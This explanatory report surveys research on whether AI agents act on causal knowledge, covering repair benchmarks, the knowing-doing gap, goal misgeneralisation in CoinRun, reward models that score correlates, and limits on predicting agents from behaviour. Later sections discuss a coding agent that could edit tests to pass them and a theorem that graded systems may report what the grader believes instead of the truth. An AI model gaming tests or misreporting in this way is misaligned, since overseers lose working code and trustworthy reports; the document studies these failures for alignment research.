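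GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. In nearly 90% of their attempts, the two GPT-6 models tested a control that acted on the true cause and changed it in the right direction. But in about half of their attempts, they never tried a repair that worked, usually because they missed the right dose or a second control. Across all the models, agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time. The main difficulty for the GPT-6 models was therefore finding a working repair, and access to code did not remove that difficulty.

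Limited memory was also part of the problem. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, though they could reanalyse earlier data with code. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole conversation, its success rate was 56%, up from 41% in its first run.

A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It repaired about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra (not counting explanations). The program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, but it could not explain the causes well. Like the language models, it failed on systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra repaired 6% of those systems, and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired none. Fixing one cause only partly improves such a system, and the agents rarely went on to find the other.

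Misleading records were a smaller obstacle in Chen and colleagues' tests. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56% of the systems whose records had been filtered in a misleading way, slightly more than its average. Agents in *CausalGame* (July 2026) face a similar filter because they see only the drones that survive, which can hide why others were lost. None of the agents tested in that game showed reliable causal thinking.

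Using more of the budget doesn't guarantee better results. In *Unsatz* (November 2026), nine agents investigated 80 hidden worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. The DeepSeek and Kimi agents used 90% of their budgets on average, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved only about a third as many worlds.

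## Whether models act on the causal knowledge they state

An agent can know the cause of a problem and still choose the wrong action. This failure to act on knowledge that a model can state or compute is called the knowing-doing gap. In the earlier example, a language model spends a health budget on gyms although exercise has no effect on health. The model may not know this, or it may be able to say so when asked but not use that knowledge when it allocates the money. It may also write out the correct calculation and still fund the gyms.

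Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A model that lacks the knowledge needs more data or better inference, while a model that has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it may only need a better prompt. If a model reasons correctly but its action doesn't follow from that reasoning, training has to change how it selects actions. The action alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to measure knowledge and action separately.

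### Correct reasoning before a wrong choice

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, on a game that works like a row of slot machines. Each button gives a random reward around its own unknown average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It must balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far.

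The researchers told the model to follow the upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard solution that gives each button a score:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the model has pressed that button and t is the total number of presses. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as n grows. The rule is to press the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite score, so a model following the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

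In a published example, the model had pressed the blue button 4 times, for an average of 0.49, and the green button 7 times, for an average of 0.79:

- Blue: 0.49 + √(2 ln 11 / 4) = 0.49 + 1.10 = 1.59
- Green: 0.79 + √(2 ln 11 / 7) = 0.79 + 0.83 = 1.62

Blue's score was nearly as high as green's because the model had less information about blue. But the other buttons were untried, so the rule required pressing one of them. Gemma correctly wrote that their scores were infinite, then pressed green because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

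This was typical. Schmied and colleagues counted the reasoning as right if it gave the highest score to the correct button, and it did so 87% of the time. Yet even with right reasoning, Gemma took the optimal action only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it took the "greedy" action, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

Gemma wrote the calculation immediately before choosing, so it had recalled the knowledge but did not act on it. However, the test of knowledge was lenient, because a model can write that an untried button has an infinite score without understanding why that button is worth pressing. When the researchers made Gemma try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the rule, so its main difficulty was exploring.

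The experiment tests knowledge of how to explore, which is related to causal knowledge but distinct from it. Pressing a button causes the reward, and no confounder hides this, so the task doesn't require working out a causal graph. The result shows that a model can fail to act on its own correct reasoning, but it doesn't show how often a model would fail to act on a cause it had identified.

### What training by reward changed

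Schmied and colleagues also trained two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to earn reward in these games while writing out their reasoning. Both then chose better buttons, and the smaller of the two explored more. A one-point bonus for each new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

The paper concludes that training by reward narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence is indirect. The researchers compared reasoning with action only in the 27B model, which they didn't train by reward. A trained model could explore more because it had picked up a habit of trying new buttons, without following its own calculations any more closely.

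Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, ran a similar comparison after training. They trained small Qwen models to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then carrying it out. In a button game, correct reasoning led to the right action 50.3% of the time after training, compared with 41.6% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The improvement was modest, and correct reasoning was rare in both cases (16.5% and 13.7%). The training also began with imitation of a larger model, so the improvement may not come from reward alone.

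Reward can also rise without improvement in how an agent gathers evidence. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found this in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which got no better, and sometimes worse, at choosing informative actions during training. The paper's explanation is that an informative action raises reward only if the agent uses the result well. When the researchers kept the same actions but had a stronger system interpret the results, informative actions correlated much more strongly with higher reward. Poor use of evidence can therefore prevent an agent trained on reward from learning to gather it.

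### Identifying a cause and choosing the next action

The most direct test of whether models act on causal knowledge is *EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), which uses first-person videos of household tasks. In one video, somebody is preparing a plate with at least 12 grapes when another person takes some. The model sees the video up to a certain moment and chooses the next action from four options. The right answer is to add grapes, but a model that ignores the missing grapes might choose to carry the plate to the living room.

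A second question about the same moment reveals the right action and asks which of four marked clips shows the event that made it necessary. Cai and colleagues put 151 such pairs of questions to 16 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred:

| | Next action right | Next action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cause right | 16.3% | 32.3% |
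| Cause wrong | 17.5% | 33.8% |

The models chose the right action 33.6% of the time when they had identified the cause and 34.2% when they had not. Overall, they got 33.9% of the actions and 48.7% of the causes right. If choosing the right action were independent of identifying the cause, they would get both right in 0.339 × 0.487 = 16.5% of cases, which is close to the 16.3% observed.

Lucky guesses weaken any link between identifying the cause and choosing the right action, but probably not enough to hide a strong one. Suppose that each answer comes from either knowledge or a random guess among four options, and that the action comes from knowledge only when the cause does too. With the same overall scores, models would then choose the right action about 43% of the time after identifying the cause and 25% otherwise.

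Cai and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that the cause question reveals the action. A model that reads "add grapes" can look for the clip with grapes in it, even if it didn't notice the theft when it had to choose an action. A correct answer about the cause therefore doesn't prove that the model knew the cause when it made that choice. The models also had to answer without reasoning, or with as little as their settings allowed.

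In two further experiments on six of the models, a written log of past actions raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Adding notes on what had gone wrong and the consequences, such as an apple rolling onto the floor, raised it by another 13.0 points, so the models had evidently failed to work out many of these consequences from the video. The notes helped most when the right action was to change the plan. Even with the notes, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 27% of the actions wrong.

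The other experiment gave the model no new information but had it first write briefly whether any event had disrupted the task and still mattered, and then choose. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 47.0% to 55.0%, and by 13.0 points on questions where it had identified the cause. In the grape example, its answer changed from carrying the plate away to adding grapes. So Gemini could work out some of the consequences but hadn't done so unprompted. Two Qwen models showed no significant gain. The baseline was answering immediately, so some of Gemini's improvement may have come from writing anything before choosing, rather than from the causal question.

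### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a small maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. As the model chose its moves, they used probes on its activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They then inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible state.

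Their measure of the gap compares the chosen move with the best move under the model's estimated beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is at A and a 20% chance that it is at B. Moving up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. The expected values are 0.8 for up and 0.2 for right, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6. Even if the agent is at B, where moving right is the best move, it has acted against its estimated beliefs.

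Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. This improvement didn't come from a clearer internal representation of the model's position. The probes identified the exact position in states outside their training data 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

These figures are only rough evidence that reasoning brought actions into line with beliefs. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A better fit between values and moves would by itself make the gap look smaller. So would less certain beliefs, because averaging over many possible positions tends to make the moves look more alike in value.

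In three decisions that the researchers picked out as failures, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. The question was separate from the decision, so the model may not have used this information when it moved.

To test what controls the choice, Okcu and colleagues edited the model's activations near the end of its reasoning, where a probe could read how settled the choice was. Shifting the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random shift of the same size. Replacing all the activations in a 12-token window with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of pairs. The edits to Othello-GPT's encoded board had worked far better, but Okcu and colleagues caution that different edits might also work on this model.

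Edits to the written reasoning had a much stronger effect. The researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested one. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

The text a model writes can steer its actions, at least when the text names the action. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, found the same in gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, which chose correctly every time when the prompt contained a decisive fact that encoded the action. But gpt-5.4-mini also followed such a fact 96% of the time when the fact came from an unrelated event. Causal knowledge rarely encodes the action so directly. For example, someone who knows that a guest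 took the grapes still has to work out that the plate needs more grapes.

### Stronger models

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 18 systems on 19,663 decisions, mostly from simulated households and text games. The researchers asked each system for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation, such as what the agent was carrying. Most of these facts are not causal, but the test shows how the gap between stating facts correctly and acting on them changes with ability. JEV and Kev-9B, fast models that choose from a list, answered without writing out reasoning, as did Gemma-4-31B. GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned before answering.

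| | Right actions | Wrong action when all facts were right | Share of errors made with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 62.6% | 30.7% | 49% |
| JEV | 76.3% | 20.8% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 17.2% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.4% | 10.5% | 85% |

Better systems less often act wrongly after getting the facts right (middle column), but such mistakes make up a larger share of their errors (last column) because they seldom get the facts wrong. The middle column is the better measure of the gap between what a system knows and how it acts, so the gap is smaller in better systems. The column overstates the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol, since many of the actions counted as wrong were as good as the official answer. In one of the simulated worlds, this was true of 96% of the actions counted as wrong after reading the facts correctly.

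Li and colleagues also built situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules fully determined the correct action. JEV answered questions about the facts almost perfectly, and it always chose the correct action when given the facts as a list. When given a record of events instead, it chose correctly only 79.1% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts raised this to 96.8%. JEV could work out everything in those answers from the record, so it had failed to use information that was already available to it.

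GPT-6.1 Sol was right 92.8% of the time when given the record, and adding its own answers barely improved its accuracy. In 60 of its 86 errors it had at least one of the four facts wrong, so most of its remaining errors came from misreading the record. This is good evidence that reasoning before acting can remove much of the gap between stating causal knowledge and acting on it, at least on short problems with explicit rules. In the household tasks, a list of relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy by only 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16, so JEV often lacked the knowledge of what to do next.

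Acting on a cause is harder when the model must judge how strongly to respond. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, came and went. The prompt described how this world worked, so the models only had to diagnose the current problem and respond. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week.

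The four models' results still differed widely. They scored between −0.23 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is the cost of a program that tracks the probabilities exactly. Two models did worse than the simple rule, although they named problems slightly faster than the other two.

In the scenarios with long-lasting problems, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when it had correctly diagnosed a problem. Some of these shortages may have been hard to avoid, because the problems models notice tend to be severe. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in these weeks, but they appear from their records to have spent more on preventing shortages than it was worth. Air freight cost $15 a unit and sea freight $4, while each missed sale cost $20.

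A model that identifies port congestion as the problem and then orders too much has acted on its diagnosis, but badly. It may have been unable to work out how much to order, which requires estimating how long the congestion will last and what each response will cost. The reference program had the exact probabilities for these estimates, while the models had only a description in words. This difference could explain why the models scored below 1, but not why two of them did worse than a rule that makes no diagnosis.

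## What the findings imply for proxies in future systems

The models that managed the importer's stock had the right goal but often pursued it badly. Training on proxies makes it more likely that a system will become skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. The system may not have learned what causes the intended goal. Even if it has, training may have tied its behaviour to something that merely accompanied the goal. Or it may raise the measurement without changing what is measured, like the teacher who alters test scores. More causal knowledge directly addresses only the first of these problems.

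### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but serve a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

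An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate understates how often it fails to pursue the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that chose at random between running right and two kinds of rightward jump. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain a difference this small.

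In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end always happened together. The rewards therefore fit either goal, just as the exercise survey data fit both the chain and the fork. To separate the two goals, Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Random placement in just 2% of levels cut these misses to about a third.

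The original agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate seemed to depend more on the end wall than on the coin, so both parts had apparently learned to favour the proxy. They could have differed in this, because the agent didn't use the estimate directly to choose its actions.

When several goals fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on its own tendencies. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, even though colour had been no better a guide than shape during training.

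A proxy can also be a real cause of the goal. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Keys do cause reward, so an agent could have the correct causal graph and still overvalue one of the causes.

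### Missing knowledge or a misplaced goal

The CoinRun agent may have ignored the coin because it had no usable information about it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) by giving the agent an expert partner that had trained with randomly placed coins. A separate network learned when to hand control to the expert. One version of this network received the raw image, and another received only the agent's features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer.

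| Input to the network that requests help | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Requests for help based on the raw image depended on the coin, while those based on the agent's features came mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

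That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. Earlier layers could contain information about the coin, or the last layers could contain it in a form that is hard to extract. Training a probe to find the coin, as researchers did with the Othello board, would be a more direct test. Still, the features closest to the agent's choice of action evidently contained little useful information about the coin. If so, the agent failed in CoinRun partly because it lacked usable information about the coin, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had such information about both the coin and the wall.

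*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes cases in which missing knowledge explains less of the failure. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following and lost reward at nearly every step, doing worse than if it had stood still, even though its inputs included its past rewards.

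In another case, Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, read ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated an answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after the user told it, it gave the correct answer, 8. It could do the arithmetic, and the prompt told it to answer when it knew all the values, but it had learned to always ask a question first. Gopher is far behind current models, so we can infer little about them from this mistake. But it shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still generalise the wrong goal from its examples.

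### Putting the difference into training

The simplest remedy is to train on situations in which pursuing the proxy no longer serves the goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples earned reward and shields protected against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the time after the last monster was gone, and they switched to apples.

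If such situations are rare in training, ordinary reward does little to make an agent learn from them. Suppose a coin gives a reward of 1 and is out of place in 0.1% of levels. An agent that always gets the coin averages 1 per level, while one that runs to the end and misses every displaced coin averages 0.999. Training to maximise average reward can easily stop at the second agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent on the situations where its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, is highest. The agent that runs to the end has no regret on ordinary levels and a regret of 1 on levels with a displaced coin, so this procedure will keep choosing those levels until the agent learns to collect the coin. The paper calls the approach promising, but it requires a level generator that can produce situations that expose the proxy,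 and somebody who can score the true goal in them.

Another option is to have a person choose between possible goals that the system identifies. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward, then used their proprietary algorithm to look for different reward functions that fitted the earlier training. It found two, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two example images. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two reward functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. One answer from a person helped a good deal here, but the algorithm first had to find the right pair of candidates, which is much harder when a goal has hundreds of correlates.

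### Reward models that score a correlate

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but language models usually train on the scores of a reward model. That model can learn from human judgements to reward a correlate of quality, such as length, before the language model's training begins.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the problem in small grid worlds. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. The reward model learns from comparisons between recorded episodes. If the agent in the recordings walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is as good a sign of success as reaching the goal. A reward model that gives high scores to still water fits these comparisons perfectly, and an agent trained on those scores can earn high ones by standing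 still anywhere.

A recording in which the agent stops somewhere else separates the two explanations. To find such recordings, Chen and colleagues' method selects the one whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's parameters. It then adds that recording to a complete ranking of the earlier ones. Placing a new recording among 20 ranked ones takes about five questions if each question halves the possible positions, and yields 20 comparisons.

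The table shows the true reward that agents earned after training on the learned reward models, averaged over five runs, with the spread between runs:

| Task | Standard method | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room, with water glass | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Lava, with water glass | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
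| Go to a door, usually the upper one | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

The wide spread in results under the standard method matters more than the averages. Some runs learned the goal and others learned the correlate from the same kind of data, so a developer who trained only one reward model would have been relying on luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the improvement is not very strong, with only five runs per task. No method did well on the door task.

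For a language model, the equivalent of the informative recording would be a pair of answers with the same content but different lengths, or two equally good answers of which only one agrees with the user. Writing such pairs means intervening on the correlate while holding quality fixed. This should help with correlates that somebody has thought of. Each grid world had one planted correlate that the researchers knew about in advance, and we can't tell from the grid worlds how well the method would work for a large reward model.

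### Answers that satisfy the grader

Even a reward model without such faults scores what a grader can see. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer grading its answers. The system can do well either by honestly reporting its own best guess about the code or by acting as an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the engineer would believe.

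Suppose the engineer grades 1,000 pieces of code and overlooks a subtle bug in 20 of them. A system that detects every bug and reports it accurately gets 980 answers marked right. A system that can also predict which kinds of bug the engineer misses can get all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the grader's mistakes are learnable, every system that is optimal under the grading is an evaluation simulator. In this example, the system with more information gives worse answers because it uses the extra information to predict the engineer.

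If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, both policies score 1,000. They differ only later, on code too subtle for the engineer. By the second theorem, training that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may then produce either policy. More careful grading therefore removes the reward for following the grader's errors, but doesn't ensure that the system is honest where the grader would be wrong.

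The word "may" matters here because the theorem gives no probability and Friedl and colleagues ran no experiments. Real training favours some policies over others, as the yellow star showed. It could favour honesty if reporting one's own belief is simpler than modelling an engineer, but it could equally favour the simulator. The theorem also applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone. A developer who could read a system's beliefs from its activations might be able to reward honesty directly, but would have to find the right variables inside the network, which involves all the difficulties of causal representation learning.

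Friedl and colleagues also point out that the theorems about robust agents take the agent's goal as given. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training environment, an agent can know all the causes and still pursue either goal in a new environment.

### Two inferences from better causal knowledge

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for every test that its program passes. It can make the tests pass by fixing the program or by editing the tests, and a correct causal graph includes both ways. An agent that has learned this graph can predict that a sound program will still pass if somebody replaces the tests with new ones. It can also predict that editing the tests would raise its reward and leave the program broken.

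One hope is that better causal knowledge will make AI systems more reliable when conditions change. The 2024 theorem about robust agents proves part of this, showing that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under the shifts it covers. But the proof holds for any goal that depends on the modelled variables, including "make the tests pass", so it also implies, worryingly, that better causal knowledge helps a system improve a proxy without advancing the intended goal.

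The experiments only indirectly support the hope that causal knowledge will help future systems pursue intended goals instead of proxies. Small agents pursued the intended goal more often when their training separated it from the proxy, which is evidence about the effect of training data. None of these experiments measured how much the agents knew about causes, so crediting the improvement to causal knowledge is an extrapolation, and expecting the same of large language models is a further one.

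The grid worlds provide some support for the worrying inference, since agents there optimised the correlate when a reward model scored it. But those agents trained on the faulty scores and could find out by trial and error what raised them. The claim that a system would reason its way to a shortcut it had never tried is an extrapolation. The system's objective would have to be tied to the score, and the system would have to work out the shortcut and then act on it. The knowing-doing gap might prevent the last step, but it is poor protection because it appears to be smaller in better systems.

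Which inference matters more depends on what the system learned to pursue in training. More causal knowledge mostly helps if the system learned to pursue the intended goal, but if it learned to pursue the score or a correlate of the goal, the same knowledge makes it better at pursuing the wrong objective. Koch and colleagues argue that such failures are dangerous because a system that capably pursues the wrong objective can do more harm as its abilities grow, whereas an incompetent one can cause only accidents.

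### What observers can know in advance

Developers want to know which case they are in before deploying a system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict about a system by watching it in one environment, without looking inside it. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in that environment and always chooses what its internal model rates best.

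In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients do well on A, and half of them do well on B. The AI then treats a new group of patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. It may seem obvious that the AI will choose A.

But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure. If A fails for all of them and B works for all of them, the success rates are 40% for A and 80% (20% + 60%) for B. If the reverse is true, they are 100% and 20%. A's advantage could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. The AI's internal model contains some value for this advantage, but its behaviour in training is compatible with the whole range, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

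An observer can rule out B only if A's worst case beats B's best case. With the same success rates, and a share x of training patients at the relevant blood pressure, this requires

x > 0.5x + (1 − x)

or x > 2/3. Prediction becomes safer as the new conditions become more familiar from training. Watching the system in several different environments also narrows the range, and so does knowing part of the causal structure. At the other extreme, if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, past behaviour rules out nothing at all.

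These figures assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. Suppose instead that the AI has developed its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure indicates good health. The lower bound on A's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If nothing is known about how the AI's notion relates to the official measure, the bound falls to −100, and the AI's behaviour gives no information about its next choice.

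Bellot and colleagues derive worst cases, and an observer who had to bet would still sensibly bet on A. Causal knowledge can also make a system easier to predict. If the medical AI were robust in the sense of the earlier theorems, its model would have to match the real effects of the treatments, so a doctor who knew those effects would know what the AI believes about them. To predict its choice, the doctor would also need to know its goal.

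Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a system's uncertainty might give some warning during use. They let the CoinRun agent ask the expert for help whenever its uncertainty about which action to take was unusually high. This helped, but the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better.
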